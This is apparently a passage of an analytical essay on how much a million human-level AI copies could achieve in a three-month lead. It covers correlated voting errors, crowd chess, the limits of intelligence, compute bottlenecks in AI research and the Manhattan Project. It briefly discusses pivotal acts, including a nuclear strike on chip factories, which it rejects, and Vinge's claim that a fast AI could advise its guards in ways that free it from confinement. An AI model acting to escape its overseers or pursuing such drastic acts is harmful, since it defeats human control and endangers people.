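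The models were also weaker. The best in Kim and colleagues' study were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, and those in Li and colleagues' were from 2024. Li and colleagues found that small models couldn't make use of a team while larger ones sometimes could, so a stronger model may be able to use a bigger team. But stronger models can also do more on their own, which leaves less for a team to add. When Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents, the weaker of two Google models did best with seven, while the stronger one did best with fewer in debates.

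Li and colleagues mention a study of larger groups, in which Qian and colleagues (2025) connected hundreds to thousands of agents in a network and let each receive only nearby information. Results improved along an S-shaped curve, rising quickly and then levelling off. OpenAI's run shows that about 10,000 strong agents can work on one problem without collapsing into confusion, but not how much of their work was useful. I can't give a meaningful numerical estimate from this evidence, but it seems fairly clear that adding agents to a well-organised large group should stop improving results long before it starts to make them worse.

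### Voting among copies

A project also has to make decisions that it can't test beforehand, such as which of two designs to build or whether a plan is safe. The obvious method is to ask many copies and follow the majority. If each of 101 voters has a 60% chance of being right and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a large enough group of independent voters is almost always right if each is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

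Copies' mistakes are correlated. Suppose each copy has an 80% chance of being right on 70% of questions, but only a 13% chance on the other 30%, where all the copies share a blind spot. A single copy is right about 60% of the time. A majority vote among many copies is right on nearly all the questions of the first kind and wrong on nearly all of the second, so it scores about 70%, even with a million copies. On the blind-spot questions, voting lowers accuracy from 13% to almost zero, because the majority outvotes the copies that had the right answer.

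A standard formula from statistics gives a rough idea of how much a crowd of copies is worth:

effective number of independent voters = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of copies and ρ is the correlation between the mistakes of any two of them, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.1, a thousand copies count as about ten independent voters, and so do a million. In the blind-spot example ρ is about 0.39, so any number of copies counts as fewer than three independent voters.

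Li and colleagues found that when agents running one model discussed philosophy questions, accuracy fell as the groups grew, then partly recovered with eight agents. One discussion they examined was about Aristotle's idea of incontinence, which means knowing that something is wrong and doing it anyway. In medium-sized groups, the agents spent their time apologising to and praising each other, and some confused the idea with a related one. With eight agents, the confused ones were outnumbered by those repeating the answer the model already favoured from its training. That answer was correct, but if the model had learned a wrong one, the majority would have drowned out the right answer in the same way.

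Discussion can also make the copies' mistakes more alike. Shehata and Li (2026), as described by Li and colleagues, found that agents sometimes went along with the group even when they had worked out the right answer themselves. A project could reduce this by collecting every copy's answer and reasons before letting any copy see the others'. It should then examine the minority's reasons, since one sound objection can outweigh a large majority.

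The other remedy is to make the voters less alike. A reader commenting on Ngo's essay listed AIs from most to least similar: exact duplicates, copies of one network with different memories, networks trained from a common ancestor, and networks with different designs. Less similar AIs probably make mistakes more independently, but they also cost more.

A different prompt is enough to give a copy different memories. Li and colleagues gave their agents different personalities, beliefs and areas of expertise, such as a sceptic who checks the logic. This changed how accurate the teams were, but larger teams still did worse after a certain point. Telling a copy to be sceptical doesn't give it knowledge the others lack. Giving copies different evidence should help more. For example, one group could read only the case for a plan, another only the case against it, and a third could work from the raw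 test results.

Further training could create real specialists, and Shulman's experiments with different ways of teaching copies would produce some along the way. But the specialists would keep any of the original model's gaps that the extra training didn't fill. Training a new model from scratch would go further, but it could use up most of a three-month lead.

Mixing models from different sources has so far helped little or made teams worse. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web searches. Teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the strong model. Teams that debated scored 2 points higher, mostly because of the stronger member. The results were disappointing partly because the mixed teams included weaker models. Under a human-level ceiling, the best models from different developers would be about equally good, so mixing them would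 sacrifice less ability. But different companies' models make many of the same mistakes today, and may well continue to if they learn from the same internet.

A project facing a decision that can't be undone would therefore gain more from a different kind of check than from more votes. If a shared blind spot makes the copies approve 10% of the dangerous plans they review, a million of them voting together would still approve 10%. A simulation or a human reviewer that caught half of those plans would cut the figure to 5%.

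## Whether some problems need a better mind

Voting, checking and good organisation help only if at least some copies can find the right answer. But a problem might need a better mind than any copy has, in which case none of them would find the answer however long they all worked on it.

### A dog's mind at high speed

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the best-known illustration in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He called a human-equivalent mind that runs very fast "weakly superhuman" and doubted that speed alone could lead to anything stronger. He asked readers to imagine running a dog's mind at very high speed, and wrote, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" Presumably the dog would have many more of the thoughts dogs already have, but none about prime numbers. Running a million fast copies would not help either,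 if a single dog has no chance at all of proving a theorem.

Vinge still thought speed mattered. In the same passage he argued that nobody could safely confine a fast mind. If its guards thought a million times more slowly, it could, over some years of its own time, come up with helpful advice that would also set it free. He also suspected that a mind whose capacity never grew would come to resemble a "repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. This is unlikely to affect a project with a three-month lead, because copies running at 30 times human speed would each live through only seven and a half years in that time.

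Chimpanzees are a more realistic comparison than fast dogs. If about 200,000 of them have been alive at any time over the past five million years, they have accumulated about a trillion years of experience. In that time they have learned to crack nuts with stones and pass the skill on, but they have not invented writing. A million AI copies running at 30 times human speed would accumulate 7.5 million years of experience in three months, less than a hundred-thousandth of the chimpanzees' total.

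Bostrom thinks some problems may be beyond humans, as writing is beyond chimpanzees. In a description quoted in Pollock's notes on *Superintelligence*, he says these problems would have many interdependent parts and no steps that could be verified separately, and might need concepts too deep or complicated for people to discover or use. A loosely organised collective could not solve them unless it first made itself more intelligent. He suggests that some scientific breakthroughs, some kinds of art and some strategic thinking might be examples. He also speculates that philosophy moves so slowly because human brains are badly suited to it, so that even our greatest philosophers, like dogs walking on their hind legs, can barely do it.

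Strategic thinking is the worrying item on that list, because a pivotal act needs a strategy that nobody can test beforehand. Bostrom also imagines a huge, well-coordinated organisation that can run almost any business and invent almost any technology, yet gets a few big questions wrong and destroys itself.

But he admits that we can't clearly see what the unsolvable problems are. The case for them rests mostly on extrapolating from other animals, which all have limits they can't notice, so we probably do too. Bostrom adds that humans are probably the "stupidest possible biological species" able to start a technological civilisation, since we got there first. This is a fairly good argument, but it counts against the human-level ceiling as much as against the copies, because if humans only just qualified, there is probably a lot of room above us.

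### The World against Kasparov

Chess offers a rare test of many weaker minds against a stronger one. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world's highest-rated player, played an internet game against the World Team, which anyone could join. Each side had about a day per move, and the team played whichever move got the most votes. Four young experts recommended moves, and players could discuss them on a public forum. Microsoft, which hosted the game, counted more than 50,000 voters. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

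The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Kasparov versus the World*, sees the game between Kasparov and the World Team as convincing evidence that large groups can solve creative problems well beyond the reach of any member. Nobody on the World Team was as strong as Kasparov, and most were vastly weaker. On one move, 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves. Yet Kasparov said he had put more energy into this game than any other, and that he often couldn't tell who was winning. He also had advisers and chess programs of his own, and he read the World Team's forum.

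One of the experts, fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, did most of the organising for the team. She kept a public tree of possible moves and replies, with the best arguments for and against each, so that people didn't waste time on lines already refuted. *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999) describes where some of the ideas came from. Krush found the team's boldest move, its tenth, while looking at positions on an old pocket chess set. An anonymous forum member called Yasha first suggested the 26th. After a grandmaster stayed up analysing its most worrying consequences, that move won the vote by less than half a percentage point.

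Kasparov apparently believed that "Irina Krush" was a front for a secret army of grandmasters. Krush denied this, but she estimated that casual voters cast 90–95% of the votes, and she reported the view that the forum's work would have been wasted unless someone passed it on to them. A chess player commenting on Nielsen's essay went further and credited the result to Krush and the grandmaster Alexander Khalifman. He thought the crowd mattered only because many of its members took good advice, while the rest scattered their votes over many silly moves. His account seems closer to the truth than Nielsen's, although Yasha's move supports Nielsen's.

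The gap in ability was also fairly small. The same commenter put Krush 300–400 rating points below Kasparov and Khalifman about 150 below him. Krush would score about 12% against Kasparov in ordinary games and Khalifman about 30%, by the standard formula for chess ratings, which counts a draw as half a win. With a day per move, the commenter would have bet on three grandmasters of roughly Krush's rating to beat Kasparov by working together.

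Later computer analysis showed that the World Team could still have drawn after its 50th move. The decisive mistake came on the 54th, when voters chose Krush's recommendation over another expert's move that would have held the draw. Following a trusted coordinator had made the team much stronger, but it also exposed the team to her mistakes.

Other crowds have had mixed results against famous players.

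| Year | Player | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Anatoly Karpov | Internet voters | Karpov won easily |
| 1999 | Garry Kasparov | More than 50,000 voters | Kasparov won |
| 2002 | Magnus Carlsen, aged 11 | Users of a Norwegian news site | Draw |
| 2014 | Magnus Carlsen | Norway | Carlsen won |
| 2024 | Viswanathan Anand | About 70,000 players | Anand won |
| 2025 | Magnus Carlsen | More than 143,000 players | Draw |

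Paul's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* recounts several of these games. In the latest, the players had five coaches and wrote more than 30,000 forum comments. TarjeiJS's *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* reports that on the fifth move, 35% of them voted for a blunder that would have lost a piece, and it came within 700 votes of being played. Carlsen said that after the opening, "they didn't give me a single chance".

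None of the six crowds won, but a draw with the best player in the world is far more than most of their members could have managed alone. However, chess suits groups because one good reply is enough to refute a bad move, so a team can check its ideas one at a time. Bostrom's hardest problems would not allow this. These games are good evidence that time and organisation can nearly close a moderate gap in ability when a problem has checkable parts, but very weak evidence about large gaps. A harder test would pit a crowd without computers against a modern chess program, which outrates Carlsen by far more than Kasparov outrated Krush.

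### Are people limited only by speed and memory?

In principle, even a beginner could play perfect chess. The game has a finite number of positions, so anyone who knows the rules and has enough paper could work out the best move in each. But there are more than 10⁴⁴ legal positions. A million copies that each examined a thousand positions per second would need about 3 × 10²⁷ years to examine them all.

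David Deutsch, a physicist and a founder of quantum computing, thinks the important question is what people can do in principle. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he argues that a brain can run any program a computer can, so its only hardware limits are speed and memory, and people can extend both with machines. Even if an alien or an AI had a special organ for concepts we can't grasp, he says, that organ would just be another computer. A device could calculate its signals, and a person connected to the device could have the same thoughts. He concludes that humans and AGIs can understand the same range of things.

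*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch as replying to the chimpanzee comparison that if our limits are speed and memory, computers can help us past them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. He cites Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." In an extract on the Oxford Martin School website, he argues from physics that brains are physical and that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical process in as much detail as anyone wants.

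If Deutsch is right, quality superintelligence can't exist, and the human-level ceiling is a fact about minds rather than an assumption. He could still agree with Vinge that speeding up a dog's mind wouldn't produce human insight. Deutsch thinks animals lack the right program, and he guesses that an ape's brain could in principle run a human mind. Vinge similarly allowed that a "cleverly rewired" dog's mind might be different. They disagree about whether a comparable improvement on the human mind is possible.

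The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults can't do tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip, and asked whether these people could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch said that they could, apart from people with brain damage, but that they might first have to learn a whole culture of logic and science. He gave the example of a man who would like to speak Mandarin and is able to learn it, but never will because he doesn't want it enough. The example fits Deutsch's theory, but it also suggests that the theory is of little use for predicting what people will actually achieve. Anyone planning a three-month project needs to know what the copies will work out in that time, which may be far less than they are capable of working out.

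Patel's more serious objection was about a cat that opens a door by jumping on the handle, without having seen another cat do it. If this is a small amount of creativity, then creativity comes in degrees, and ours may have an upper limit too. Deutsch replied that the cat's genes supply a very sophisticated program, which involves no creativity. His whole theory depends on this sharp division between creativity and programmed behavior, and he gave Patel examples of it rather than a proof.

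Even if the division is real, being able to compute something doesn't mean understanding it. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* objects that a person with unlimited paper and time could probably calculate an enormous number step by step and still not understand what it meant. Suppose someone had the program of a vastly better mind, and it needed only 10¹⁴ operations per second, the figure Cold Takes uses for a human-level AI. A person doing one operation per second on paper would need about three million years to reproduce one second of its thought.

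Copies wouldn't have that difficulty, since their computers could run the program at full speed. Universality means that the project's machines can run any program, including one that would solve the project's problem, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will find that program.

Human history is better evidence for what minds like ours can do. People 50,000 years ago had much the same brains as we do, but no writing, cities or physics. Most of the change since then came from larger populations, more time and better ways of storing and sharing what people learned. In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo likewise attributes the difference between humans and chimpanzees to culture.

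The chimpanzees' trillion years suggest that culture needs a certain kind of mind to get started. Perhaps each generation adds almost nothing until minds pass some threshold, after which each can build on the last. AI copies would start well above that threshold, with most of human culture already in their training. We can't learn from history whether there is a second, higher threshold, because we have never met anyone who has crossed it.

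### Would people have found a pivotal act already?

Human failure to find a pivotal act might also be evidence that human-level thinking isn't enough. This argument came up in online replies to a debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky. One participant denied that an AI would need to produce insights much faster than people do. He thought existing knowledge was enough to cause a catastrophe that would set AI back by decades, for instance by launching nuclear weapons at every chip factory, and that steady research might be enough to design a safe AI. His opponent asked why nobody had come up with a workable pivotal act if people produce insights fast enough. The opponent objected that the nuclear plan wasn't workable and that designing a safe AI led straight to the smarter-than-human AI that was supposed to be unnecessary.

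Taken literally, this argument is about the rate of insight, which fast copies would raise. It counts against them only if no amount of human-quality thinking could produce the missing insight. The same reasoning would also have implied in 1900 that human intelligence was not enough to build an aeroplane, because nobody had built one yet.

One reply is that very few people have tried. If a thousand people had failed, the chance of success per attempt could still be high enough that a million copies would easily succeed, but it could also be so low that they would have no real hope.

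Even a huge workforce's chance of finding a plan would depend heavily on how hard the plan is to find. Suppose the copies put in 33 million working years during a three-month lead, but duplicate each other's work so much that this counts as only 33,000. They would be almost certain to find a plan if finding one takes 5,000 working years on average, but would have only about a 3% chance if it takes a million.

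Some people may also have found plans that, like Yudkowsky's real candidates, seemed too disreputable to propose. So we can infer less from the lack of a published plan than we could for a problem in mathematics.

People also lack the speed and unity that some plans would need. A scheme that requires a million skilled workers to spend months on one task, in secret and without quarrelling, is useless to any human organisation, so anyone looking for a plan that people could carry out would reject it at once or never think of it. Pollock's notes include Bostrom's remark that large human groups can hardly ever be completely united in purpose, while a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid the problem. I expect the copies would have a wider choice of plans for this reason alone, even if they were no better at thinking of them. But their unity wouldn't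 extend to governments or chip companies whose help they needed.

The opponent in the online exchange wrote that humans can't carry out a pivotal act with their current knowledge and resources. Knowledge and resources are worth separating here. If people know what to do but it would take ten million working years, they have failed for lack of labour, and copies could help a lot. If they know what to do but nobody with the power to do it is willing, as with the nuclear plan, then more thinking helps only if it persuades someone or turns up another way. (That plan would also kill a great many people, so it is hard to call it a decisive improvement in humanity's prospects.)

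So the argument has some force against plans that need only a fairly simple idea and a few people, because somebody would probably have thought of one and tried it. It has very little force against plans that need an enormous amount of work.

### A ceiling shared by everyone

Some pivotal acts may need a better mind than a human's, but if no such mind is possible, nobody can carry them out. Suppose that designing nanomachines takes more than human insight. Then neither a careful project nor a reckless rival could use them, whether to burn all the GPUs or to kill everyone. Under this assumption, it doesn't matter that a superintelligence would have found a better plan. The question is which acts human-level minds could carry out given enough thought, and whether those acts could stop the dangerous things such minds could also do.

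If attackers and defenders have the same limit on their intelligence, the most exotic dangers are ruled out, but there may still be no remedy for the rest. Defence can be harder than attack. For example, it might be feasible to make a new disease but not to stop every possible one.

Human-level minds can keep adding to what they know without becoming more intelligent. In 1900 nobody could have explained how to make a computer chip, and people later learned how without better brains. AI copies that kept building on each other's work might develop technologies that look superintelligent to us. A few months of failure wouldn't show that a problem needs a better mind, because it might only need decades of work by human-level minds.

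The height of the ceiling matters too. Copies limited to the level of an ordinary professional might be unable to do things that exceptional people have already done, while copies that matched the best human in every field at once could do things that nobody has done. If human knowledge consisted of 100 fields, there would be 161,700 possible combinations of three, and for most of them, probably nobody alive has mastered all three fields. Three specialists could have the same knowledge between them, but one of them would have to realise what to ask the others.

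Some of Bostrom's interdependent problems may seem to need a deeper mind only because no one person can keep all the parts in their head. A ceiling this high would also considerably weaken the argument from past failure, since no human has ever had such a mind.

The situation is different if the ceiling is only the limit of one project's model. A task that is too hard for that model today may be possible for a rival's better model next month. The rival could use an attack that the project had assumed was impossible, which would bring back Yudkowsky's original danger. Even a defence that stops everything human-level minds can think of might fail. The project's copies would therefore have to finish their work before anyone trained a better model.

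The project would find it hard to tell which kind of ceiling it had hit. Disappointing training runs look much the same whether the cause is a law of nature, poor data or a method that somebody else will soon improve. The copies could investigate by trying to build a better mind, but if they succeeded, they would have created what most people who propose pivotal acts fear. A cautious project would probably have to assume that a rival could build one, and choose an act that would prevent this or still work afterwards.

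### Do more able people make more great discoveries?

Bostrom's imagined planet would have 700,000 Einsteins because people vary in ability and a few are exceptional. Copies of one model don't vary in that way, so a project running a million copies would have a million Einsteins on the first day if the model is as good as Einstein, and none otherwise. Even among humans, a larger population raises the ability of its best member only slowly. If ability follows a normal distribution, the best of a million people is about 4.8 standard deviations above average, and the best of ten billion is about 6.4.

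A million Einsteins might not make a million times as many great discoveries as one. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 5* compared four lists of significant advances and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He thought the number of scientists had grown by about the same factor, so the total number of advances hardly changed. If he is right, adding able people to science produces almost no additional significant advances.

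But this was an informal count in a forum comment, and the method may have produced the result. People who compile such lists tend to pick the few most impressive achievements of each period, so a period with a hundred times as many good discoveries may not get many more entries. Another reader asked whether progress would stay the same if we cut science back to its size in the 1700s, which is very hard to believe.

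The first reader blamed limited attention. Scientists can read only so many papers, and they mostly read the ones that others have already cited, so a lot of good work goes unnoticed. Running copies faster wouldn't solve this, because they would write more as well as read more. A project would need a better way to pick out the important results. It could at least have copies read everything and test the promising ideas, however little known the people who proposed them.

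Extra people can also speed up a discovery that would have happened without them. As the same reader pointed out, James Watson and Francis Crick were racing other scientists to find the structure of DNA, and somebody else would probably have found it within months. The few months gained by having several teams in such a race matter very little over a century, but they could matter a great deal to a project with a three-month lead.

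One of the readers who blamed a shortage of easy discoveries had seen them run out in his own field, the study of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experimenters won a Nobel Prize by putting some on a surface, attaching a few wires and taking measurements at low temperature. Some years later, a publishable experiment might require a large, flawless sheet covered with a layer of boron nitride, a second sheet on top that must not touch the first, and precisely placed wires. A million brilliant copies might have thought of that experiment much sooner, but somebody would still have had to build the device and test it.

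## Experiments, construction and human decisions that set their own pace

Building and testing things accounts for much of the waiting time in the time formula, and it takes just as long however fast the copies think. Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* lists five things that limit what intelligence can do. These should constrain copies limited to human-level intelligence at least as much as the geniuses he imagined.

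One limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells grow at a fixed rate, people take time to answer, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the last one. Another limit is missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are also too complex to predict. When three bodies orbit each other, tiny errors in their starting positions can grow so quickly that a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than today's computers. People impose limits too, and Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fears have held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators. The last limit is physical law. Nothing travels faster than light, stirred pudding does not separate again, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

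Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first. Over time, he expects intelligence to make it possible to work around most of them, though never around physical law. For example, researchers might learn to run experiments in a dish that now require live animals. But he was writing about the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, and a project with a three-month lead would do nearly all its work while the limits were tightest.

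### A drug that still needs patients

Rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows how much waiting can remain after AI has helped develop a drug. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. According to Pharmacally's *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Developed Rentosertib into Inhalation Trial*, the company has cut early discovery to about 12–18 months. Insilico Medicine (2026) reported that in an earlier, smaller trial, patients taking 60 mg daily could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks.

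In September 2026 the company announced that the first patient in the final, Phase 3 trial had received the drug. The lead investigator said in the announcement that they expected approval to take three to four years if all went well. In that time, doctors have to find enough patients, treat them and follow their progress, and regulators then have to reach a decision.

Faster thinking would hardly shorten any of these stages. Even if copies had discovered the drug in a day, they would have saved at most a year and a half, and the three to four years before approval would have remained. Adding hospitals to the trial could help find patients sooner, and regulators could decide faster if they chose to. But the disease progresses over years, so doctors need many months to see whether a drug slows it. Drug trials are among the slowest experiments, and testing a new chip or piece of software takes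 far less time.

### When thinking can't replace equipment

Economists have a standard formula for inputs that only partly replace each other, the constant-elasticity production function:

output = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is the amount of equipment, L is the amount of labour (here, thinking), and a is the weight on equipment. The number ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ) and measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of equipment, a firm with an elasticity of 0.5 will use 0.5% more equipment per worker.

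Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and the weights are equal, so that ρ is −1 and a is 0.5. The formula then becomes

output = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

With one unit of each input, output is 1. Ten times as much thinking with the same equipment raises it to 1.82, and a million times as much raises it to just under 2. No amount of thinking can raise it past 2, because the term for equipment never shrinks. This is Amdahl's law again, for a job in which half the work can't be sped up.

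The result depends heavily on the elasticity. The table shows the factor by which output would rise if a project added thinking but no equipment, with equal weights throughout.

| Elasticity | 1,000 times the thinking | 1 million times the thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 3.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

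Above 1, thinking can replace equipment almost entirely. At an elasticity of 2, a million times the thinking would raise output about 250,000-fold.

*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a study of AI in developing economies, cites an estimate by Oberfield and Raval that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in the United States is 0.5–0.7. At those values, a project with unlimited AI copies and a fixed stock of equipment would get only two to five times as much done. But the estimate describes ordinary workers and machines, and nobody has measured what happens when one input grows a millionfold.

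### How far thinking can replace chips in AI research

The best-studied case is AI research, where the equipment is computing power for experiments. The copies would have reason to do this research even if their intelligence could not exceed human level, because it could make them faster and cheaper to run.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. The more computing power per researcher a company bought in response, the more easily it could presumably replace one with the other. Their estimate was 2.58, high enough for copies to get around a shortage of chips.

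They then measured equipment by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, rather than by raw computing power. Near-frontier experiments are close in size to the company's largest training runs. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

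The two results come from the same 27 yearly observations. They differ because computing power became cheaper, while the largest training runs grew so much that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. Over the same period, the companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. If raw computing power matters most, they were buying more of something that had become cheap, which would be expected if it can replace researchers. But if near-frontier experiments matter most, the companies were spending more on something that had become expensive, presumably because researchers couldn't replace it.

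So a lot depends on whether the results of small experiments carry over to large models. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and validate, which favours the pessimistic estimate. However, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that companies may have found these improvements because they were building ever larger models and had little reason to look for others. A project with a fixed number of chips and a million researchers would look for improvements that take less computing power to find.

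The data are also too poor to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed that each company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. In their second model, this means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, which would mean that experiments used nine times as much computing as those runs. They call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive.

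Tom Davidson had made the optimistic case a few months earlier, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He was replying to Epoch AI, which had used an elasticity of 0.7 taken from American manufacturing. By his calculation, that figure would mean no number of AI researchers, however clever, could speed up AI software progress more than about sixfold with today's chips. He found this implausible because he thought factories have few uses for extra thought, whereas AI researchers can run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and improve every part of the software. His best guess was an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, which allows at least a 32-fold speedup.

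Davidson also argued that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, so the supposedly fixed input isn't fixed. He added that if only near-frontier experiments counted, progress should have slowed over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips. This is a fairly good argument against the estimate of zero, though the number of researchers was also growing. He argued separately that the economic estimates cover more workers but not smarter or faster ones. Only the point about speed fully applies under the ceiling.

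The newer evidence is suggestive at best. METR (2026) had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks the set-up was wasteful, because the agents always had powerful chips available and ran too many tests. Even a large share doesn't show how easily better thinking could reduce the cost of experiments. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts computing at about two-thirds of AI companies' research input. If the elasticity is 1, a thousandfold increase in researchers would then raise research input only tenfold.

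AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* guessed that abundant AI labour might make progress 2 to 20 times as fast, and stressed how unsure they were. If "abundant" means unlimited and the weights are equal, those guesses correspond to elasticities of 0.5 to about 0.8. This range seems more believable than either of Whitfill and Wu's extremes, if only because the researchers know what they would do with the help. The guessed speedups are also far below the 370-fold limit from Tadepalli's model, which leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

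Better evidence wouldn't be hard to get. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results, perhaps using AI agents instead of people to save money. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the chips or both.

### The Manhattan Project

The American project to build the atomic bomb is probably the clearest case of human-level minds changing the balance of world power in a few years. Most of the effort went into making the fuel rather than designing the bomb. A bomb needs either plutonium, which hardly exists in nature, or uranium rich in one of its rare forms. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the project's spending through the end of 1945.

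| Part of the project | Cost in dollars of the time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mainly uranium enrichment | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, plutonium production | $390 million | 21% |
| Special operating materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos, weapon design | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | $27 million | 1% |

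The workforce was even more lopsided toward building and running plants. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found that employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, with at most a couple of thousand people working for Los Alamos. According to PBS's *What Was the Manhattan Project?*, three-quarters of the workers were at the Oak Ridge enrichment operation. These figures understate how much of the work was thinking, because the plants' budgets also paid the engineers who designed them, but most of those employed were builders and plant operators.

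Wellerstein writes that in late 1942 the bomb existed only on paper. Construction took about a year to reach full strength and peaked in early 1944. After that, the main job was running the plants. The first test took place on 16 July 1945, and the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki followed in August.

A million fast copies could have done the weapon calculations in days, but that would not have made the Hiroshima bomb ready any sooner. It was a simple gun that fired one piece of uranium at another, and its designers finished months before Oak Ridge had made enough uranium. Copies would have helped most with the plutonium bomb, which was much harder to design because ordinary explosives had to squeeze a sphere of metal almost perfectly evenly. But the designers had no data showing that plutonium needed this method until 1944, when they measured samples from a reactor and found that a gun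 would set it off too early.

Copies could also have designed the plants faster and perhaps chosen better which ones to build. Nobody knew which way of enriching uranium would work soonest, so the project built plants for three. The two big ones cost $512 million and $478 million, together about half the budget. Better predictions might have saved a lot of money but not as much time, because the project built the plants at the same time.

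As a rough estimate, if copies had finished all the planning and design on the first day, builders would still have needed well over a year to put up the plants, and the plants would have needed roughly another year to make enough fuel. The first bomb, which took nearly three years, might have come several months earlier. For a project with a three-month lead, that saving would matter, but much less than the two years that remained.

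The Soviet bomb project offers a partial check on this estimate, because spies had given it much of the American design and everyone knew by then that a bomb was possible. Wellerstein cites estimates that it still used about 600,000 people in total, compared with roughly half a million in the American project up to August 1945. The first Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima. The comparison is imperfect, because the war had devastated the Soviet Union and the country was short of uranium. But it suggests that having much of the design in advance saves little of the physical work.

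### Ways of shortening the wait

Simulation replaces a slow physical test with a fast calculation. Writing and checking the program takes a lot of ordinary expert work, which many copies can supply. Simulation works best where scientists already know the governing laws and can measure the starting conditions, as with much of chip design. They don't know the laws or the starting conditions well enough for a living patient, and more programming can't make up for missing measurements. In principle, thinking can replace some equipment completely. Davidson mentions the extreme case of AIs that work through a neural network's arithmetic in their own reasoning instead of running the experiment on chips, though he admits this isn't feasible.

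Choosing experiments better can save more time, but it often requires insight. If exactly one of 1,000 candidate materials works and each test takes a month, testing them one by one could take 83 years. If researchers can test mixtures, they can put half the remaining candidates in each test and find the right one in ten months. They can cut this to one month by numbering the candidates in binary, which takes ten digits, and making one mixture for each digit, containing every candidate with a 1 in that place. They test all ten mixtures at once, and the ones that work show which digits of the right candidate's number are 1s. Humans found this method long ago, so the copies would know it, but whether they could find an equivalent for a new problem would depend on their insight.

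The gain from better choices depends on how often people overlook what their data already show. *Intermediate Superintelligence* suggests that a much smarter AI might be only about three times as productive as human researchers if each advance needs a lot of routine work to produce the information for the next, but a thousand times as productive if people regularly miss breakthroughs that the existing data would support.

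Biology offers some evidence that people overlook possible discoveries. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but according to Amodei it took another 25 years for anyone to realise it could edit genes. He thinks many such discoveries don't depend on each other, and that enough talented researchers could make them at least ten times as fast. If so, AI copies as good as the best biologists could start on hundreds of overlooked ideas at once. But he picked his examples because they succeeded, and each idea would still need laboratory work.

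Running many experiments at once takes more equipment and routine planning, but not better thinking. The Manhattan Project did this on an industrial scale when it built three kinds of uranium enrichment plant in parallel. Running tests in parallel shortens a search only when the tests don't depend on each other, and it never shortens a single test. Trammell points out that this limit applies even to AI research, because each training run contains computations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes each run finish sooner.

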